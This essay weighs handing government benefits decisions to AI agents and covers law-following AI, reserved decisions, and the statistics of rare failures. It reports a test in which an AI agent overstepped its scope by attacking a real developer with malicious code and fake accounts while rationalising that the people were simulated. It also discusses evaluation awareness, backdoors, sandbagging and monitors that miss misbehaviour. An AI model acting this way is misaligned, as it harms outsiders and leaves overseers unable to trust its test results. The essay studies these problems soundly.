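That report is about AI far more capable than the systems of its time, but much less capable AI is enough for smaller abuses. Suppose a minister tells the benefits agency to stop paying the organisers of a protest. If caseworkers handle the claims, the order has to pass through several people, any of whom might refuse, ask a lawyer or call a journalist. But if an AI agent handles them, one administrator could change its instructions in an afternoon.

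The Max Planck experiments offer some evidence that software is more obedient than people. In the die-roll task, people acting for someone else followed fully dishonest instructions 42% of the time, while GPT-4 followed them 93% of the time. In a tax game, the rates were 26% for people and 61% for GPT-4. The models tested are now old, the stakes were small, and newer models may refuse more often.

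People don't reliably refuse wrongful orders either. Many participants cheated when told to, and Australian officials ran Robodebt for years despite an early legal warning. Staff who can refuse such orders can also obstruct lawful policies they dislike. But an organisation that replaces its staff with one agent loses the chance that somebody will object. Forethought accepts that restrictions on government AI may slow its adoption, and prefers safeguards that leave it nearly as useful.

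### Agents that follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building agents that can refuse orders. A law-following AI would be loyal to the person it works for, but would refuse illegal orders and wouldn't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only to keep its boss out of trouble. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also argues for building agents that accept the law as binding, because the threat of punishment may not deter them.

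O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as the standard for agents because elected legislatures make laws and courts settle disputes about what they mean. Under their proposal, governments would test agents before using them in sensitive roles and require a minimum score. Courts might cancel official orders issued by agents that don't follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a complete ban on government agents would be wise, partly because officials may need AI to supervise other AI. They would therefore let agents make some decisions that others would reserve for people.

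It faces several difficulties:

- **Training.** Developers can't yet make a model follow any set of rules reliably. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal side of the proposal could work but doubts that legal compliance would last once developers had trained it in.
- **Interpretation.** If the minister's lawyers say that stopping the protesters' payments is legal, the agent has to decide whether to believe them. It could predict what a court would say, but many rules that bind governments never reach a court. A single judge's ruling might also change the behaviour of every agent at once, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest panels of randomly chosen judges.
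- **Rigidity.** Participants in the workshop compared automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law. A caseworker may accept a form that arrives a day late, but a strict agent might not.
- **Testing.** *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found very few published tests of language models against the law of war. One of the few gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted refusals. But in *WARBENCH* (2026), a model's tendency to refuse military prompts was a poor guide to whether it obeyed the law when it did take part.

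An agent could also be too willing to obey. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether 18 versions of AI models would help users get round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or should have allowed an exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, but often refused anyway. The cases were invented requests from ordinary users, so they don't show how an agent inside a government would behave. Still, if a general seized power, an agent that deferred to rules in this way might enforce the general's decrees.

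AI agents that follow the law would probably be most useful against plainly illegal orders, such as an order to forge a doctor's note. They would do little about a cruel policy that a legislature had properly passed.

### Drawing up the list

An agency could start with every action the agent is able to take and pick out four kinds for people to decide. For the benefits agency, the result might look like this:

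| Kind of decision | What people decide | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible: nobody could undo the harm in time | Stopping the only income of someone who would lose their home | Gather the records, and keep paying until a person decides |
| Coercive: it punishes or forces someone | Accusing a claimant of fraud, or taking a debt from wages | Show a caseworker the mismatch in the records |
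| Constitutional: it affects basic rights or who holds power | Cutting off a whole group, or giving the police a list of protesters | Report that someone asked for this |
| About the agent's own oversight | Raising its payment limit, or choosing which decisions auditors see | Report its own faults, or ask for a smaller role |

Irreversibility is the weakest reason to reserve a decision permanently. If the agent made half as many irreparable mistakes as caseworkers, keeping it away from irreversible decisions would hurt more people. The agency may not have good enough evidence to trust the agent with those decisions now, but better evidence could change that. The case for the other three depends less on accuracy. A person accused of fraud can reasonably expect an accuser who has to answer for the charge. An agent that controlled its own oversight could remove every other limit on the list.

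The UAE's new law instead keeps decisions with people when they require discretion. By itself, that test would reserve many harmless judgement calls for people, but it would still have allowed an agent to raise Robodebt's debts, because averaging someone's income takes no discretion.

The list of reserved decisions has to be short enough for people to do the work properly. If people decided 3% of the 2 million claims and each took an hour, the agency would need about 36 full-time caseworkers. If it reserved every refusal, perhaps 15% of claims, it would need about 180, close to the 200 needed to check each of the agent's recommendations for ten minutes. The agency could save time by reserving decisions only in the direction that could harm the claimant, so that the agent could restart a payment but not stop one.

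The minister shouldn't be able to change the list alone, or the order about the protesters could simply come with an amendment.

### The case for letting AIs decide

Forethought has also published a personal guest post by a visiting scholar that argues the opposite. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, because future AIs could be kinder, wiser and faster than people. They could also keep questioning their values, whereas people seldom look hard for the right answer to a moral question and often ignore it when they find it. On this view, a permanent list of reserved decisions could preserve human moral mistakes.

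Bentham's Bulldog would first require strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims. The AIs would also need stable preferences, a willingness to revise their values for good reasons, skill in philosophy, great intelligence and good results in lower-stakes work such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog says current models aren't coherent enough, so the argument gives the benefits agency no reason to hand fraud accusations to AI in 2026.

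Bentham's Bulldog's essay challenges the idea that some decisions should be reserved for people forever. Robodebt was a human policy, and a thoughtful AI might have refused to carry it out. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that on several plausible views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. But voters can remove a representative who decides badly. If AIs controlled the legal system, as Bentham's Bulldog expects they eventually will, people would have no obvious way to take that power back. O'Keefe and colleagues' preference for law applies here too, because a morally reflective agent might overrule an elected government based on a moral theory few citizens share.

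### When people only sign

Leaving a decision with a person may protect very little if that person just signs what the agent has prepared. Reviewers often follow the machine's recommendation, and a caseworker with 150 proposed fraud accusations a day has about three minutes for each. The claimant can blame the official who signed, but that may be unfair if the official had too little time to read the file.

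Requiring officials to sign off on decisions may offer some protection against a flagrantly unlawful order, even if they review each case in a hurry. A caseworker who misses an error in one claim might still notice 400 accusations against people who attended the same protest. This works only if officials can see the pattern across cases and can refuse to sign without losing their jobs. Several officials must also be required to agree, because a minister can usually find one who will comply.

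Protection against ordinary mistakes takes more time. The caseworker should read the evidence and reach a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and should have decided enough similar cases unaided to recognise a weak one. Mateescu's condition about preserving skills matters here, because an agency that automates all the easy claims removes the work new caseworkers learn from. The agency may have to keep some easy claims for trainees, even if the agent would decide them faster and just as well.

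## Whether tests predict how an agent behaves in service

A safety case, a rule for promoting agents and a comparison with caseworkers all rely on tests to predict how an agent will behave in service. People who want more proof before a handover doubt that tests predict this well enough. Others think current tests, with monitoring after launch, already give an agency most of what it needs.

How well tests predict an agent's behaviour in service probably depends on the kind of failure. If a benefits agent misreads one rent record in 200, a test on 10,000 old files will show about 50 of these mistakes, and the rate in service should be similar if the records are similar. Tests are much less informative about behaviour that occurs only when the agent is stuck, when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking, or forty steps into a case that no tester imagined.

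### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

In their study of military command and control, Richard and colleagues looked for what established testing methods take for granted about the system under test. They drew their 240 practices from 26 documents and also interviewed a dozen specialists. They found eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. Each has an equivalent in a benefits office:

| What testers assume | How the benefits agent could break it |
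|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into groups, so one tested action can stand for the rest of its group | Two suspensions of $700 look alike in a test plan, but one claimant has savings and the other is about to be evicted |
| Testers know what the agent will read | It chooses which records to look up, and a letter that a claimant uploads may contain text that it treats as an instruction |
| The agent's connections to other systems stay as they were in the test | The tax office opens a new database and the agent starts using it |
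| Repeated runs are independent samples from one stable process | One early misreading affects every later step, so two runs on the same file end in different decisions |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory of last winter's cases alters how it treats new ones, though the software version is the same |
| The goal stays fixed | Under orders to clear a backlog, it begins to put speed ahead of checking earnings |
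| Parts that pass their tests separately also work together | One agent shortens the letters to claimants, and leaves out a question that a second agent needs answered |
| A person understands the system, and has the time and authority to step in | The supervisor sees 8,000 decisions a day and can't tell which ones are odd |

Military examples can be more alarming. In one invented scenario, an agent that allocates forces proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test plan would class both as "reassign a unit" and test only one. In another scenario, an agent reorders a campaign's priorities. It may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted, and the tester sees the same output either way.

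Richard and colleagues worked from public documents, so testers in classified programmes may have already solved some of these problems. Caseworkers also break most of the eight assumptions, since they choose what to read, remember old cases and disagree about the same file. Agencies still let them decide claims, but agencies have long experience of how caseworkers go wrong and very little of how agents do. The study is therefore a good reason to doubt that an ordinary software test plan is enough, but a weaker reason to think that no evidence could be enough.

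Richard and colleagues think the documented methods can't support a broad claim that an agentic system will behave acceptably. They think four narrower types of claim are still possible if the methods for them mature: claims about a bounded set of tasks and conditions, about the steps the agent took as well as the result, about a limit that software enforces while the agent runs, and about how much results vary from run to run.

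The agency could replace the claim that the benefits agent "decides renewals correctly" with a narrower one. It could claim that on renewals of up to $1,000 with an unchanged household, the agent opens both the rent record and the earnings record before it decides, that the payment software blocks anything larger, and that when testers run each file 20 times, the agent reaches the same decision every time on 99 files in 100. Checking that the agent opens both records matters because an agent that never opened the earnings record could still guess right on most files and would pass a test of outcomes alone.

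Some of the evidence can come only from service. Richard and colleagues want agents introduced in stages, monitored for changes in behaviour and goals, and measured against fresh baselines. They also want an expiry condition on the evidence and a named owner for whatever remains unknown. An agency would then have to keep renewing its approval. They didn't assess how to show that a person can supervise the agent, because that requires studies of human operators, and this leaves a large gap.

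### Right once and right every time

Repeatability is the easiest of the eight assumptions to quantify. Richard and colleagues cite research in which language models gave varying answers to the same input, even under settings that users expect to remove all variation. An average over many files can hide this variation. In an invented example, the benefits agent decides 1,000 test files once each and gets 970 right. Testers then run every file ten times, with small changes to the wording of the claimant's letter, and the agent gets only 870 files right every time.

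An agency that stopped after the first round would report 97%. It would not know that, for one file in ten, another attempt or a reworded letter would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Two claimants in the same circumstances could then get different decisions, with no way of knowing why.

Small inconsistencies can matter much more in long tasks. If each of 20 steps goes right 97% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, all 20 will go right only 54% of the time. Agents do notice and fix some of their own errors, so the real figure is usually higher. An agency can measure it by running the same complete cases many times, which takes computing time but very little staff time.

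### A test that reached real people

Recent evidence comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026, when AISI was measuring the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. The agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

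In the worst run, the agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the real target might use. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of the challenge with several models and found 10 in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. Those runs included 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted without permission in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

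AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In a statement quoted by The Record, it also admitted that it had not anticipated the "extent and severity". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports AISI's caution that the test conditions don't reflect how customers use the model. A benefits agent has no reason to attack a software project, but it will get stuck on cases, and under pressure to finish it could find its own way to proceed when a document is missing.

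METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had run 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 in June, before the model's release. It couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The tasks measured ability and weren't meant to predict the attack. An agency that reads only capability scores may learn almost nothing about what the agent will do when the permitted route is blocked.

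### Telling the agent that the target was real

During the attack, the agent called the maintainer a "persona", as if the exercise's designers had invented the account. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the agent, and the remedy would be clearer instructions.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, removed its misleading descriptions of people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. These indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet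 access responded to its actions.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. But when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section that explicitly told the agent not to attack worked much better than adding facts, but it still continued in three of 25 runs, which is worrying for such a clear order.

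Asking an agent about the rules does not directly test whether it will follow them. The benefits agent may correctly tell a tester that it can't stop a payment without two weeks' notice, and still stop one without notice near the end of a long and difficult case. Only a test in which the agent does the whole job, with obstacles, would check for this directly.

The agent's explanations were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed to a settings file for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers have. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training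 rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they say their evidence for that cause is indirect because they lack details of the training.

Other models behaved similarly, though less often. Six of the seven in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

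They then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios, each a hacking challenge with a tempting target outside its scope:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Very little: it raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | It stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated |
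| Opus 4.8 | 8% | It ran out of working memory in 153 of 200 runs, so the true rate may be higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | It stated in 24% of runs that the responses were fabricated |
| Opus 5 | 1% | It suspected an alignment test more often than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | It also suspected a test more often |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | It also suspected a test more often |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | It mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, not because the attack was wrong |

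Anthropic's newer models clearly did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the cause was better training or a better ability to recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently credit better alignment, because the training and the ability to recognise tests changed at the same time. Their caution seems right, and it makes the fall from 60% to almost nothing hard to use as evidence for a handover.

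### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The figure shows that the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, not that it believed this, behaved differently as a result or planned to deceive anyone. Tests would still predict the behaviour of a model that recognised every test but behaved the same everywhere. The figure also comes from alignment evaluations, which tend to offer unusual temptations, so ordinary work such as rent renewals might arouse much less suspicion.

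A clean test result is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in service if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs but mentions in 960 of them that it might be in a test. Only the other 40 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and in some of those it may have suspected a test without writing that down.

Suspicion can also distort results in the opposite direction. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated from its belief that somebody is testing its alignment. A test could overstate the danger if the model thinks the people are imaginary and does things it wouldn't do to real ones. But a model that thinks someone is judging its conduct may behave unusually well, which could hide the danger. GPT-6 Astra's 32% might therefore be too high, and Opus 5.5's 0% too low.

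An agent can also believe that real work is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model showed this belief in the company's internal traffic. That traffic was mostly a different kind of work, but the same rate would affect about 60 of the benefits agent's claims a day. If the agent took less care with claimants it thought were imaginary, some real people would suffer. For this reason, the researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

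Developers publish little about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, which is what an agency most needs to know. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state, and had a second model score each transcript from its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the score indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

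A benefits agency can partly avoid the problem. Its agent does the same few jobs thousands of times, so the agency can run it on live claims in a parallel trial, with the same files it would see in service. This works for testing ordinary accuracy, but less well for testing whether the agent would abuse an opportunity, because somebody has to plant the opportunity and it can look artificial.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

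An agency might also worry that someone has tampered with the model to give it a hidden loyalty, which is a concealed tendency to favour a particular person or organisation. With such a loyalty, the benefits agent might be lenient with claims from one landlord's tenants, or help a future government punish its opponents.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a range of such attacks. Ordinary tests find political bias fairly easily when it shows up everywhere. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until it meets a condition the attacker chose, and testers are unlikely to try that condition by chance. Backdoors are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant one in models of very different sizes.

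The hardest case is a model that secretly serves someone in whatever way the situation allows, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and skill for this but might gain them soon. An agent that creates fake accounts on its own initiative weakens that judgement somewhat, although serving a secret interest for months would take considerably more awareness and skill.

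Researchers can test an audit by planting a flaw and seeing whether the auditors find it. Anthropic researchers did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), training a model to pursue a concealed goal and having four teams look for it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not find it.

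*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by AISI researchers and others, had a worse result. Some of its five models were trained to underperform on purpose, and the auditors couldn't reliably tell them from the honest ones. Extra training brought out the full ability of the models that were holding back, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, so using it as a test would lead to false accusations.

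Both experiments are more than a year old, and auditors now have better tools, though they also face more capable models. A benefits agency normally has only a customer's access, like the team that failed. A clean audit done with that access is weak evidence that nobody has planted anything. The agency would do better to get a report from someone with deeper access, and to limit what a disloyal agent could do.

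### The case that present evidence is enough

People who would hand control to agents can accept most of this and still disagree with the conclusion. They can point out that the worst behaviour came from one model, in a hacking exercise with its safeguards off, and that later models from the same company almost never repeated it. Developers also no longer rely on a test score alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its claim that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely on several arguments, including experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, and an analysis of the actual training. If these arguments fail for different reasons, together they are more convincing than any one alone. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

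Tools that read a model's internal state also help because they can reveal suspicion that the model never writes down, but they still need to be checked against known cases. The 43% figure depends on one AI interpreting measurements of another, and nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how often those interpretations are wrong.

Records of real use are another source of evidence. After Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests built by a partner organisation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. The result suggests that such incidents are rare, though most of the transcripts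 probably gave the model no chance to do anything similar. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low because of the incidents.

Monitoring can also fail. Many monitors are AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the other incidents, because the agent's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

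This is less serious for a benefits office, because staff can check payments against rent and earnings records instead of relying on the agent's explanation. The case for handing control to the agent is therefore strong where the agency can check results against facts and correct mistakes, as with small renewals. It is much weaker where reviewers must rely mostly on the agent's own account, as with a disputed disability claim, or where even one serious failure would be unacceptable.

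### Results that would settle it

The most direct evidence would be a record of how well tests had forecast failures in service. Before each launch, an organisation would use its tests to predict how often each kind of failure would occur, and publish the prediction. After launch, it would count the failures in a random sample of real work. If 30 agencies did this and the true rates were nearly always within twice the forecast, people who distrust tests should start to trust them for that sort of task. People who already trust them should stop if the true rates were often five or ten times higher than forecast.

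Researchers could measure the effect of evaluation awareness by giving a model the same tasks in versions that look more or less like tests, confirming that its suspicion rises and falls, and comparing its conduct. If it behaves equally well throughout, a figure like 96% hardly matters. If it behaves worse as its suspicion falls, the low rates for newer models partly reflect their awareness of being tested. Researchers could start with the models in AISI's replay, where the competing explanations are already clear.

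Audits need to be tested in blind trials, in which an outside body plants various flaws in some models and leaves others clean. It would then publish the share of flaws that auditors found and the share of clean models they wrongly flagged. The auditors would need to have the same access as a real customer or inspector. If they found 95% of the flaws in such trials, with few false alarms, and the flaws were ones they had not seen before, a clean audit would be strong evidence in a model's favour.

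These results would not automatically apply to a new model, but if the method had forecast well over several generations of models, that would be a reason to trust it on the next one. That record would mostly cover failures common enough to measure. A fault that appears once in a million decisions could be missing from both the tests and the benefits agent's first several months of service, so the forecast would look accurate until the fault occurred.

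## How much evidence shows that failures are rare

If reviewers check 30,000 of the benefits agent's decisions and find no mistakes, the agent may still have faults. One that affects a single claim in a million would probably not appear in a sample of that size. But finding no mistakes does rule out high error rates, and reviewers can use the sample size to calculate an upper limit on the rate.

### The rule of three

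If the agent gets each claim wrong with probability $p$, and the claims are independent of one another, the chance that it gets $n$ claims right in a row is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution to

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

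$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, after $n$ independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. To show at this confidence level that the agent errs less than once in 10,000 claims, the agency needs about 30,000 independent cases without an error. The 95% means that an agent with an error rate of one in 10,000 or higher would have at least a 95% chance of making an error in those cases. It isn't the probability that this particular agent's error rate is below one in 10,000, which also depends on what the agency knew beforehand.

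A single mistake raises the number of cases by more than half:

| Errors found | Cases needed to claim fewer than 1 error in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |
| 4 | 91,500 |

The agency has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans on 30,000 claims, finds one error and carries on to 47,400, it gives a bad agent two chances to pass. With two chances, an agent whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the vendor fixes the fault instead, the agency has a new version to test and should normally restart the count from zero.

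A short test also rejects many good agents. An agent that makes one error in 20,000 claims, half the permitted rate, would process 30,000 claims without an error only 22% of the time. It would pass the longest test in the table, which allows four errors, about half the time.

At ten minutes a claim, checking 30,000 decisions would take three people a year. To support a claim of fewer than one error in a million, the agency would need 3 million decisions without an error, which is 18 months of its entire workload and about 300 person-years of checking. Showing that the agent does better than the present caseworkers takes much less checking. If caseworkers get four claims in 1,000 wrong, about 750 error-free decisions are enough. An agency can therefore often check enough decisions to show that an agent makes fewer ordinary errors than its caseworkers, but seldom enough to show that a disaster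 is very unlikely.

### Long tasks and repeated attempts

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes a 50-step task correctly about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰). At 8,000 claims a day, with 50 steps each, about 390 would go wrong. Keeping errors below one claim in 10,000 would require each step to fail no more than about once in 500,000 attempts.

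Because an average hides inconsistency, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports both the average share of runs that succeed and the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) gives an example of an agent that succeeds at least once in three tries 97% of the time, but succeeds in all three only about 34% of the time. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each try at every task would be expected to produce these figures, since 1 − 0.3³ is about 0.97 and 0.7³ is about 0.34.

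An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average, but it succeeds three times in a row on 70% of tasks, twice the share of the other agent. The two agents need different remedies. If errors are random, the agency can run each claim three times and take the majority decision, which would cut a 3% error rate to about 0.3%. If the agent always fails on the same claims, voting doesn't help, but the agency can find out what those claims have in common and send them to caseworkers.

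For most claimants the average matters more, because the agent decides their claim only once. Inconsistent approvals and denials still erode trust, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The paper also measures whether the agent takes similar steps to reach its result each time, because varying steps make auditing harder.

Measuring consistency takes many runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 trials a 2.2% chance of satisfying eight users in a row. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The lower figure is the share of all possible sets of eight runs, chosen from the ten, that contain no failures. This formula is right on average over many tasks, but for one task with ten runs it can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used 500 tasks with ten runs each, which is a better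 basis for an average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences.

### When one model decides every case

Running 100 files 300 times each would produce 30,000 results, but the agency would learn much less from them than from 30,000 different files. Even different files can provide overlapping evidence when one model decides them all, because it repeats the same error in applying the rules to every claim. Two hundred caseworkers would each misunderstand the rules slightly differently. If the model misreads one supermarket chain's payslips, it will probably misread them for all the chain's employees.

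Survey statisticians have a formula for this. When cases come in clusters of $m$, and $r$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same cluster, $n$ cases are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. If $r$ is 0, the outcomes in a cluster are unrelated. If $r$ is 1, the whole cluster succeeds or fails together.

Suppose the 30,000 test claims come from 300 employers, with 100 claims each. Even a correlation as small as 0.05 makes the divisor 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 30,000 claims count as only about 5,000. A test with no errors would then support an error rate below one in 1,700, rather than one in 10,000.

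The formula is only a rough guide when failures are very rare, and the correlation is hard to measure. A clean run contains no failures, so it can't show whether failures come in clusters. The agency would have to estimate the correlation from milder, more common mistakes, such as wrong dates in letters, or assume a cautious value.

The agency can also design a better sample. Ten claims from each of 3,000 employers would take the same amount of checking and count as about 20,700 independent cases. Spreading the sample over the year also reduces clustering. If every test claim dates from March and the agency changes its application form in April, the 30,000 March claims are in effect one large cluster and provide no evidence about the new form.

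### One failure in a billion hours

In aviation the tolerable failure rate is far lower. Regulators want any failure that would bring down an airliner to be so unlikely that no aircraft of the type ever suffers it. They usually take this to mean one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby (2011) explains one way to derive this figure in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years will fly about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures. For none of them to be likely in 10 million hours, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours.

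By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, with 95% confidence, would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined possible shortcuts, including testing many copies of a system at once. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would have to run for an average of 114 years to produce a single failure.

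Another shortcut is to fix each bug and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Testers also can't confirm independence when joint failures are this rare. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century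 of testing will probably not produce one. An agency that has three AI models vote on each claim can't assume that the models fail independently either, and would have the same difficulty confirming it by testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that testing, reliability growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice can each support only limited claims about dependability. Combining them supports stronger claims, but these can still fall several orders of magnitude short of what some systems need. Many readers thought the paper set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone could demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied this and said the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

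The benefits agent has an advantage over flight control software because an agency can replay old claims much faster than they originally arrived. Butler and Finelli calculated that very high reliability becomes testable if a system handles few inputs in service and testers can run them much faster. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, the million-year test would take 1.3 years.

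But someone still has to know the right answers to mark the tests. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt was then whether the test set-up and marking could be trusted. If the benefits agency's reviewers notice only four errors in five, finding none in 30,000 claims supports an error rate of at most one in 8,000, not one in 10,000. If the reviewers share the agent's misunderstanding of a rule, they won't notice the resulting errors, however many claims they check.

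### How aviation certifies software anyway

Aviation regulators ask manufacturers for evidence that developers built the software correctly, rather than asking them to measure a software failure rate of one in a billion. Under DO-178B, the standard that Rushby describes, software whose failure could destroy an aircraft must meet all 66 objectives, compared with 28 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. For example, developers must trace requirements through to the code and the tests, and people outside the development team must do some of the checking.

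It isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose an explanation. Let $q$ be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault at all, and $f$ the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The probability of $n$ flights without a failure is

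$$q + (1-q)(1-f)^n$$

The first term does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If careful development justifies 99% confidence that the software has no dangerous fault, it has at least a 99% chance of never failing dangerously, even over hundreds of millions of flights.

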